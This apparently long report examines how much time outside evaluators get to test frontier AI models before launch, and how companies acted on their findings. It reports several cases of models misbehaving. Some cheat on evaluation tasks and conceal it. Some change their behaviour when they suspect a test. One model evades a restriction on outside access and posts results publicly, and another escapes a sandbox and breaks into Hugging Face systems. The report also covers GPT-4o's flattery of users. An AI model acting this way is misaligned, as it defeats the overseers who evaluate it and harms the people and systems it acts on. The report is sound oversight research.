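US AISI and UK AISI had similar trouble when they tested o1 before its release that December. The early version they tested often made mistakes when calling tools and formatting its output. Staff ran the tests on a small set of tasks, looked for faults that held the model back, and adjusted the prompts and software. They then ran the full set, found that some faults remained, made more corrections, and ran everything again. The institutes expected users to discover more techniques for improving the model's performance, because users would have longer to learn how to work with it.

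The two institutes also tested the same model on different hacking tasks and got quite different results. US AISI gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 challenges, and it solved 45% of them at least once, compared with 35% for the best of the other models tested. UK AISI used its own set of 47 challenges. Of those it rated suitable for a technical non-expert, o1 solved 79% and the best other model solved 90%. Each solved 46% at the next level up. A government that had only the British hacking results might have concluded that o1 was no advance, and an evaluator with one short window and one set of tasks could not notice the discrepancy.

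Repeating a test is less useful than improving it. In ten attempts at each of the 40 American challenges, o1 solved 18, or 45%. It succeeded in 35% of its attempts on average, and would have solved nearly 99% of the challenges if every attempt had had that same independent chance of success. But it succeeded in about 78% of its attempts at the 18 challenges and in none of its attempts at the other 22, so another ten attempts would probably have added few new successes. A better scaffold or a limit above US AISI's 100 messages per attempt might have added more. Both institutes spent much less on each task than paying a person to do it would have cost, and they warned that their results might therefore understate the model's abilities.

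These examples are two years old, and measuring how a 2026 model's score rises with more days or computation would give better evidence. Building a scaffold may now take evaluators less time because developers do some of the work. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding scaffold for the test of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it provided assurances about elicitation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An evaluator who follows the developer's guide will avoid the worst mistakes but will also inherit any weakness in the developer's methods.

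A thorough evaluation can also make the next one quicker. After evaluating GPT-5, METR judged that small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models escaping human control. Three months later, METR was able to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in two weeks, partly by checking whether it was such an improvement, and concluded that it was. Mozilla similarly tests only the riskiest parts of a new Firefox version. METR's approach fails if the developer describes a large change as a small one, or if a model gains an ability suddenly.

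### When the tests are too easy

METR often summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. It times skilled people on various software tasks and estimates the length of task, measured by how long those people take, that the model would complete half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

METR could not settle on an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

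| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 11,400 hours is more than five and a half years of work for one person. Excluding the runs where the model cheated made the estimate so uncertain because it removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. More runs could narrow each interval, but METR still wouldn't know which scoring rule to use, because a model that cheats on a task may or may not be able to do it honestly.

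METR considered none of the three figures robust, but it still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. This evidence is reasonable to use but weakest for a model that departs from the trend, which is the kind evaluators most need to catch.

Better tasks would help, but evaluators have to build them before a model arrives. After its tasks failed to set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, METR said it would need more hard tasks ready to use. To calibrate a task that takes a skilled person 40 hours, an evaluator has to pay someone for a full week to attempt it once, and one attempt gives only a rough measurement. Evaluators can't do this for dozens of tasks during a two-week test. Funding and staff between launches may therefore matter more than a few extra days of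 testing before a launch.

Anthropic did not run its automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. It relied most on the judgment of its staff, who had used the model extensively in their daily work and did not think it was close to replacing them. Such experience grows with time, but only once the developer gives its staff the model, and an outside evaluator with API access has little of it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

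### Models that suspect a test

Extra days don't help testers find a problem that a model hides whenever it suspects a test, and such suspicion seems to be increasing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for its automated audits. In these audits, an AI investigator with tools for examining a model's internal state reviews each transcript, and a second model scores how far the audited model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The share of high-scoring transcripts was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

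A model that notices a test could become more cautious, or it could decide that nothing is at stake and become less cautious, so these percentages don't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better than it would have in ordinary use. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. An evaluator could discard the transcripts in which the model suspected a test, but the situations that look most like tests may be the ones where dangerous behaviour would be easiest to see. METR had a similar difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, where leaving out the doubtful runs removed the most useful data.

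Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Claude Opus 4.6 said less often than Opus 4.5 that it was being tested, but thezvi quotes Anthropic's warning that further analysis, inside and outside the company, suggested the model could often tell tests from real use even when it didn't say so.

Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, before the model's launch on 5 February. It gave no formal assessment. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. Some of that work would presumably have gone into separating the model's real tendencies from its behaviour in tests. More time would have helped Apollo only because it would have developed new experiments, as repeating its existing tests for another month might have achieved very little.

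Apollo's decision not to judge the model is also the clearest example on record of a short testing window weakening a finding. Anthropic launched the model without a conclusion from Apollo. Declining to judge was more honest than giving a confident answer based on weak tests, but it left Anthropic with no adverse finding to respond to.

Access to a model's reasoning can sometimes reveal things that extra evaluation time can't. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of cheating. This check would fail if a model wrote misleading reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid teaching its models to do this by not penalising them for what they write in their reasoning.

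METR found the visible misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and hiding what it had done, and so would probably have caught worse tendencies too. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer problems, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. Evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell real improvement from better concealment, and METR considers this impossible in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation.

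### How much time remains after the results

A company also needs time to act on what evaluators find. METR finished evaluating o1-preview on 9 September 2024, three days before launch. It delivered preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before launch. UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, starting on 13 November 2025. That left about four days, including a weekend, before the model's release on 24 November.

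If any of these evaluations had found a serious flaw, the developer could have added a filter or restricted access before the launch, but it could hardly have retrained the model and repeated the tests without postponing. The evaluators may have shared worrying results earlier, which would have given the developer somewhat more time. The dates don't show whether the companies would have postponed.

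METR's work on Mythos 5.2 left Anthropic almost seven weeks before release, but only because METR tested an early snapshot. An evaluator could test early and then repeat the most important tests on the release candidate, though that requires two periods of access.

For harms inside the company, the relevant date is when staff start using the model widely. In a survey, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked AI companies whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. Its published answers cover five companies, three of which answered this question. One completed the tests before, and another completed them after. The third had beforehand completed all its outside tests for hacking ability, scheming and the model's awareness of its own situation, but not necessarily the rest.

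Companies' rules for internal use also differed. One said it had no formal risk management requirements for broad internal deployment, while another applied the same requirements as for a public release. Three self-reported answers can't establish what is usual, but they do confirm that at least one developer had outside tests finished in time for the public launch and too late to protect against harms from early internal use.

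### Which evaluations become public

miclchen's record includes a model only if someone has published an exact or approximate access time, and outside evaluators tested many other models for an unknown length of time. The average of the published access times is therefore a poor estimate of the industry average.

It isn't obvious whether published testing times are longer or shorter than usual. Developers may be more willing to disclose that evaluators had three weeks than that they had two days, which would make the published times longer. But evaluators are more likely to mention their time when they think it was too short, as METR did with o3, which would make the published times shorter. Press accounts described shorter testing of o3 than METR had, so a published figure may not represent everyone who tested the same model.

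The record also covers few companies. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR evaluated after release without the companies' involvement. For Google DeepMind, miclchen found only that outside groups had access to Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in 2024. The list has no entries for Meta or xAI.

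METR published its report on GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after the model's launch, and its report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than four months after that model's launch. These publication dates can also mislead, because METR may have given the developers its results sooner. But the public could not have used either report to judge the launch when it happened.

Developers also have some control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Opus 5.5 before METR approved the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned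 readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

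## AI launches that went ahead despite short tests or doubts

For a few launches, press reports, court testimony and the companies' own explanations show what a company did when its own testers had doubts, which access times don't reveal. Journalists mostly investigate launches that employees complained about or that went badly, so these cases can help explain how a deadline does damage but not how often. Most of them involve OpenAI, partly because so many of its current and former staff have talked to reporters, often anonymously.

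### One week for GPT-4o

In 2023 OpenAI adopted the Preparedness Framework, under which staff rate each new model for several kinds of severe risk. The company promised not to release a model that scored above "medium" until new safeguards had lowered the score to "medium" or below. GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to use the framework.

OpenAI's leaders set the launch date, and testers squeezed the framework's evaluations into one week. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post anonymously that some of the safety team had felt pressured to rush, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said in the article, which the Sun Journal reprinted.

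The party is weak evidence that the tests didn't matter. Many employees expected the model to pass, and a company can plan a party and still cancel it. Whether OpenAI had planned for a bad result matters more. A representative of its preparedness team, also anonymous, told the Post that in April the team had agreed on a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

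A fallback like this gives managers less reason to dispute a bad test result, because a company that has promised a launch loses much less by switching to a slightly weaker model than by cancelling. But the plan only works if testers find the problem before the launch, and it doesn't give them more time to look.

The team also prepared for the short window by holding dry runs in the weeks before and spending hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators in several cities ready to start when the model arrived. It warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time to analyse them. Boehm had the same complaint about rushed software reviews. Hiring more testers can shorten a test without giving a committee more time to think about the results.

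OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", although the launch had been stressful for its teams. The preparedness representative said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that OpenAI was rethinking its approach. The company held back some features for more safety work, even though the launch date for the rest of the product was fixed. Voice conversations were delayed until the autumn, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

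Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, argued that a short test of the final model isn't necessarily a serious problem. If evaluators have already tested a recent checkpoint and it was far below any dangerous threshold, the final model is unlikely to cross one. Suppose a company must act when a model scores 50 on a hacking test, and the last month of training has never added more than ten points. A quick check of the final model is enough if the checkpoint scored 20, but the company needs to test the final model thoroughly if the checkpoint scored 45.

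OpenAI did use earlier checkpoints. According to a safety update published eight days after the launch, more than 70 outside experts had helped to assess GPT-4o, and the company built tests from the weaknesses they found (OpenAI, 2024). But Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI's framework seemed to rely on testing the final model, whereas Anthropic's policy relied on a safety margin, though Stein-Perlman later added that OpenAI's wording may have been ambiguous. Outsiders knew that GPT-4o was no higher than medium in any category, but they couldn't tell how wide its margin was because OpenAI hadn't published the scores.

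The margin was narrowest for persuasion, the model's ability to change people's beliefs. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024, citing people familiar with the project, that an analysis after the launch had found GPT-4o above OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's system card, published in August, almost three months after the launch, rated the model's persuasiveness just inside the medium range, which the framework allowed. A longer test would have changed the rating but not the launch if the Journal's sources meant the line between low and medium. If they meant the line above medium, OpenAI should not have released the model under its own rules.

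On either reading, the deadline probably weakened the findings, because the first analysis seems to have missed something that a later one caught. There is less evidence that the deadline reduced the findings' influence on the decision to launch, since OpenAI had a fallback and nobody has described a warning that OpenAI ignored before the launch.

Persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from the framework in April 2025, is also hard to test before release. An AI safety researcher anonymously told Fortune (2025) that it is more amorphous than risks such as helping with a cyberattack. An extra month of testing might therefore have produced a more careful rating of GPT-4o without settling how dangerous its persuasiveness was.

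### Days for o3

In the same update of May 2024, OpenAI promised "additional time for safety testing before major launches". Eleven months later, as OpenAI prepared to release o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had instead reduced testing time. The newspaper cited eight unnamed people who said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate its models, according to Investing.com's summary of the story, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

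Testers had spent six months on GPT-4. One current tester called the new pace "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Another person, who had tested GPT-4, told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months of testing.

If that is typical, a few days of testing are very unlikely to be enough. Suppose testers need 60 days on average to find a particular dangerous ability, and their chance of finding it is the same every day. They would have about an 11% chance of finding it in a week and a 95% chance in six months. But the tester didn't say how many people had been looking for those abilities or whether anyone had done so from the start. GPT-4 was also unfamiliar, and by 2025 evaluators had a much better idea of what to look for.

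The six months also gave OpenAI time to train GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests and let the testers try again. Lauren Kahn, a researcher who examined how the model might help with attacks on military systems, was surprised by how detailed its instructions were. She and other security testers found that its answers became considerably safer over the testing period, the Financial Times (2023) reported. A test that lasts a few days leaves no time for such changes, so it can limit both what testers find and how much their findings improve the model.

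A more specific complaint concerned elicitation. OpenAI had said it would build special versions of its models to test for misuse, for example by training them further on biological data to see how much help they could give. This takes custom datasets and outside experts. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

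OpenAI replied that automated tests had sped up its work. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said there was no standard requirement for extra training of this kind, and that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the models it released. A former member of its technical staff said testing checkpoints was bad practice.

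Automation works well for tests that already exist, but it does little to address the complaint about special versions, because someone still has to collect the data, train the model and judge its output. OpenAI's point about checkpoints is plausible but hard for outsiders to check.

The Financial Times published its story five days before o3's release on 16 April 2025, so its sources couldn't have known what problems users would find. Their accounts also don't describe every tester's experience, since METR had three weeks. The deadline probably weakened the findings of testers who had only days, especially if nobody gave the model extra training. More time would have changed the launch only if it had led those testers to find a serious danger, and there is no public evidence that it would have.

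### The ChatGPT update that felt off

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, by then the default model in ChatGPT. Users immediately complained that it flattered them, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. When one user jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Sycophancy can be dangerous when a user is angry, suicidal or losing touch with reality.

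OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published a detailed post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on The New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Together, the two pieces give the clearest public account of a company launching a model despite its testers' doubts.

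The problem began in training. ChatGPT's model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as correctness and safety. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A small change in how much each signal counts can change which answer wins. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.72. If it counts for 70%, the flattering answer wins by 0.76 to 0.68. OpenAI thinks the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testers couldn't see the combined effect until engineers put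 the changes together, shortly before evaluating the model for launch.

OpenAI then checked the update in several ways.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
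| Trial with a small share of users (an A/B test) | Ratings, preferences between answers, and how much people used ChatGPT | Users liked it and were more likely to return each day |
| Hands-on checks by expert testers | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers thought it was slightly off |

None of the formal tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. The trial was especially bad at detecting sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause it. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in a trial too, so another month of testing would mainly have made OpenAI more confident in a misleading result.

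The two accounts differ on how clearly the expert testers had identified the problem. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on checks, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which ran these checks, found the update too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going. Three unnamed employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

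If OpenAI is right, the testers' finding was vague and gave managers little to act on. The employees' account implies that the team had already identified the problem, and that its finding was reasonably specific but had little influence.

OpenAI says it considered whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It decided to launch because users in the trial had liked the model, but later called this the wrong decision. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was to give automated tests and the trial more weight than the testers' concerns.

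OpenAI's decision was easier to defend at the time than in hindsight. Testers may often dislike a change of tone, and a company that stopped whenever one of them felt uneasy would reject many good updates. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Its post-mortem gives no figure for how often testers had felt the same unease about updates that turned out well, which would help readers judge how much weight that unease deserved.

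Neither account mentions a deadline. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it had not announced the update in advance and had no promised date to meet. It could probably have waited a few weeks without customers noticing. The pressure came instead from the share of users who returned each day or week. By April 2025, this had become an important measure of success at OpenAI, and this version had improved it.

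The update is therefore a clear example of a waiver but weak evidence about deadlines. More time could have helped if OpenAI had used it to build a test for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own test. OpenAI could also have asked people for comments, not just ratings. After the release, users described the problem in words, and OpenAI understood it within two days.

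### After the rollback

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers' doubts. The company disclosed the testers' doubts in a longer post-mortem on 2 May.

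The previous version, from late March, which OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and the March update was one of them. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because the March version was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor. The decision to keep the March version fits the definition of a waiver better than the first decision, since by then the company knew what the problem was. OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model until August.

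Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized, and three died. The April update can't account for most of this harm, because it was public for less than a week and some of the conversations began earlier. Altman and other leaders had already received emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. It is also uncertain how many of the nearly 50 people would have had a crisis anyway.

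OpenAI monitored for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not for signs of distress. A small trial would also have had difficulty detecting such users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. At that rate, a trial with 100,000 users would include about 70 of them, too few to noticeably change an average rating.

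OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the trial looks good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model first and comment on it, and publish the known limitations of even small updates. The first promise is the most important because it would allow testers' doubts to block a launch. A sycophancy test would catch a repeat of the last failure, but nobody may have a test for the next one, and a tester's unease may again be the only warning.

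GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared the two judged GPT-5 safer for people in distress, but some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A team that must meet such a target by a fixed date has a strong reason to prefer the version that brings users back, even if testers have doubts about it.

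### Bing in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, that was supposed to review powerful models before release. According to Microsoft (2023), the companies set up the board's procedures in 2021, and it reviewed GPT-4. But Microsoft gave GPT-4 to some Bing users in India before the board approved it. OpenAI's directors saw this as one of the warning signs that led them to briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a TechCrunch report on a trial in 2026.

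Microsoft gave Semafor a different account in 2023, saying it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 using earlier models. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft switched to GPT-4 later in the trial.

A user in India complained in November 2022 about disturbing replies from Bing's chatbot, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft launched the new Bing to a limited group the following February. The chatbot soon told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine. Microsoft's staff had apparently missed some of the earlier complaints. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* describes a report that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about launching an unfinished product.

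Microsoft had roughly three months between that complaint and the launch, which is longer than most outside evaluators get with a model. More time would have helped little unless someone had passed the complaints to the people deciding whether to launch. OpenAI's warning did reach Microsoft, but it wasn't enough to stop the launch. Microsoft was racing Google to add AI to search, which may explain why it went ahead, but none of these accounts shows that it did so to meet a fixed date.

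*Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts how Yusuf Mehdi, who headed Microsoft's consumer marketing, defended early release. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," he told Axios. His argument has some merit, since Bing's worst behaviour appeared in long conversations with real people, and some of Mythos Preview's appeared only in real use. But Microsoft had already run a trial with real people in India. Testing in public is useful only if the company reads the complaints and is willing to act on them before it expands the launch.

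A rushed safety board might still have noticed a problem, but skipping the board left it no chance to find problems or raise objections.

A later case may have been similar. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no". She testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit business, but hers is one person's account of a conversation. The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), but the verdict didn't settle whether the company had followed its safety procedures.

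### Late and missing safety reports

Companies sometimes launch a model before they publish anything about its safety. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 that April without a published safety report, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published a model card in August.

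A late report doesn't prove that testing was short. A company may finish its tests before launch and take longer to write them up, or it may consider a model too similar to its predecessor to need a report. But until the report appears, outsiders can't tell whether the company finished the evaluation or skipped it.

Findings also carry less weight when they are published late. Outside experts who don't know what tests were run can't object to gaps before the launch. The company's own staff have less reason to be critical, because a report they write after the launch can only defend the decision or embarrass the company. A safety report could also serve as the kind of written justification that helped people in Fehrenbacher and Smith's experiment, but only if managers have to finish it before they decide.

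If Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks later, the report could have appeared with the model. There is no public evidence that the report would have changed the launch. Outsiders had even less information about Grok 4, since they couldn't tell from the launch what xAI had tested or for how long.

### Gaps in the evaluations of 2026 models

Several launches in 2026 went ahead with openly incomplete evaluations. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo Research, and METR couldn't determine a firm upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

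More time might have let Apollo reach a conclusion about Opus 4.6, though that conclusion might not have delayed the model's release. A few more days would have helped METR much less with GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR's tasks were not hard enough and the model cheated on them.

These evaluators reported uncertainty rather than a specific danger, so their reports can't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI would have overruled a clear warning. OpenAI has also treated doubt as a reason to wait. In September 2026, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

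## AI launches that safety findings delayed or restricted

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI changed several launches because of safety findings. They added safeguards, limited who could use a model, and in one case abandoned a release planned for the following month. They also paused training and internal use, usually after an incident.

### Safeguards against an unconfirmed danger

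On 22 May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Its safety framework required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's tests ruled this out for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and the plans of those who had Opus 4's help scored about 2.5 times as high as the plans of those who had only the internet. Anthropic considered this result too close to its limit to dismiss.

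Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if the company can't show that a model is below a capability threshold, it must treat the model as having passed it. Anthropic therefore launched Claude Opus 4 with filters for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and with tighter protection against theft of the model's weights. It said it hadn't determined whether the model needed these safeguards.

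A rule like this changes the effect of a short deadline. In the earlier example, a model had a 20% chance of a severe problem, and testers had about a 5% chance a day of finding it. Suppose one company adds safeguards only if its testers find the problem. If they have five days, 78% of the models with the problem will ship without safeguards. A second company adds safeguards unless testing brings the probability of the problem below 5%, which takes 32 days without a finding. If its testers have only five days, it will add safeguards to every model, including the four in five that don't have the problem.

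Rushed testing at the first company therefore exposes the public to danger, while the second company ends up with unnecessary safeguards and wrongly refuses some requests. The second company also has a good reason to start testing earlier, because it can't avoid the safeguards otherwise.

This works only if the safeguards are ready. Anthropic had prepared its own in advance, and said that adopting them early made releases simpler. A company that needed two more months to build a filter would still have to postpone the launch or grant a waiver.

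The company could also lower the standard, and about a week before the launch, Anthropic narrowed its security requirements so that they no longer covered theft of the weights by some of its own employees. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, criticised the company for changing its rule at the last minute.

### Mythos Preview and its rivals

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, although the company's framework didn't require this. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that the model had by then been available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks. Most outside evaluators get less time than that with a model.

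Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model, Mythos Preview, by restricting access while its main rival was close behind. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. *How OpenAI’s recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic’s gated Claude Mythos* (Buntz, 2026) compared the two companies' published scores. Mythos Preview led clearly on six of nine benchmarks, but on CyberGym, which tests hacking, it scored 83% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%.

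The companies didn't test under identical conditions, and similar scores don't prove that GPT-5.5 could find unknown flaws in major browsers without help. But if rivals are this close, one company's restraint may keep a dangerous ability from the public for only a few weeks. That delay still helps if the partners use it to fix their software. Defenders without access benefit less. Buntz cites a New York Times report that the European Commission had met Anthropic at least three times without getting access to the model.

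### Failures that appeared only in long sessions

In 2026 OpenAI let a limited group of staff use a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during this use that the company's existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model.

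In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark it was working on came with instructions to publish them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restriction on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and then published the results. OpenAI quickly closed the public entry, but other people working on the benchmark had already seen and used the result.

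Weeks of testing might not have revealed this if each test had lasted only half an hour. An evaluator with a fixed number of hours must choose between many short tests and a few long ones, and an approaching launch date is a reason to choose short ones because they produce results sooner.

OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better in long sessions. It also built a monitor that examines the whole session, because a series of actions can be harmful even if each looks acceptable alone. OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards over the next several weeks.

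This is good evidence about failures OpenAI had already seen, but weaker evidence about new kinds. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, made a similar point about a later OpenAI model in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He said that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily address the cause.

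Monitored use may also become less informative. The long-running model wrote in its reasoning that it was getting around a security check, which makes such behaviour much easier to spot. But Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that the company's ability to rely on monitoring models' reasoning is "progressively diminishing".

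### The pauses before GPT-6 Astra

A different OpenAI research model caused a more serious incident that July. During an evaluation of its hacking ability, it escaped an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no plans to release the model, and the evaluation itself led to the harm, so postponing a launch wouldn't have prevented it.

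OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

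OpenAI said it also slowed down because it had determined on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the highest rating for hacking ability in its safety framework. The company insisted that its new measures weren't simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The order of events partly supports this, because although the first restrictions followed the breach, OpenAI extended its monitoring of Astra after the 7 August determination.

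OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is hard to accept in full, because Anthropic had also found evidence that its models had broken into real systems during evaluations.

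On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines the threshold as the ability, given the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

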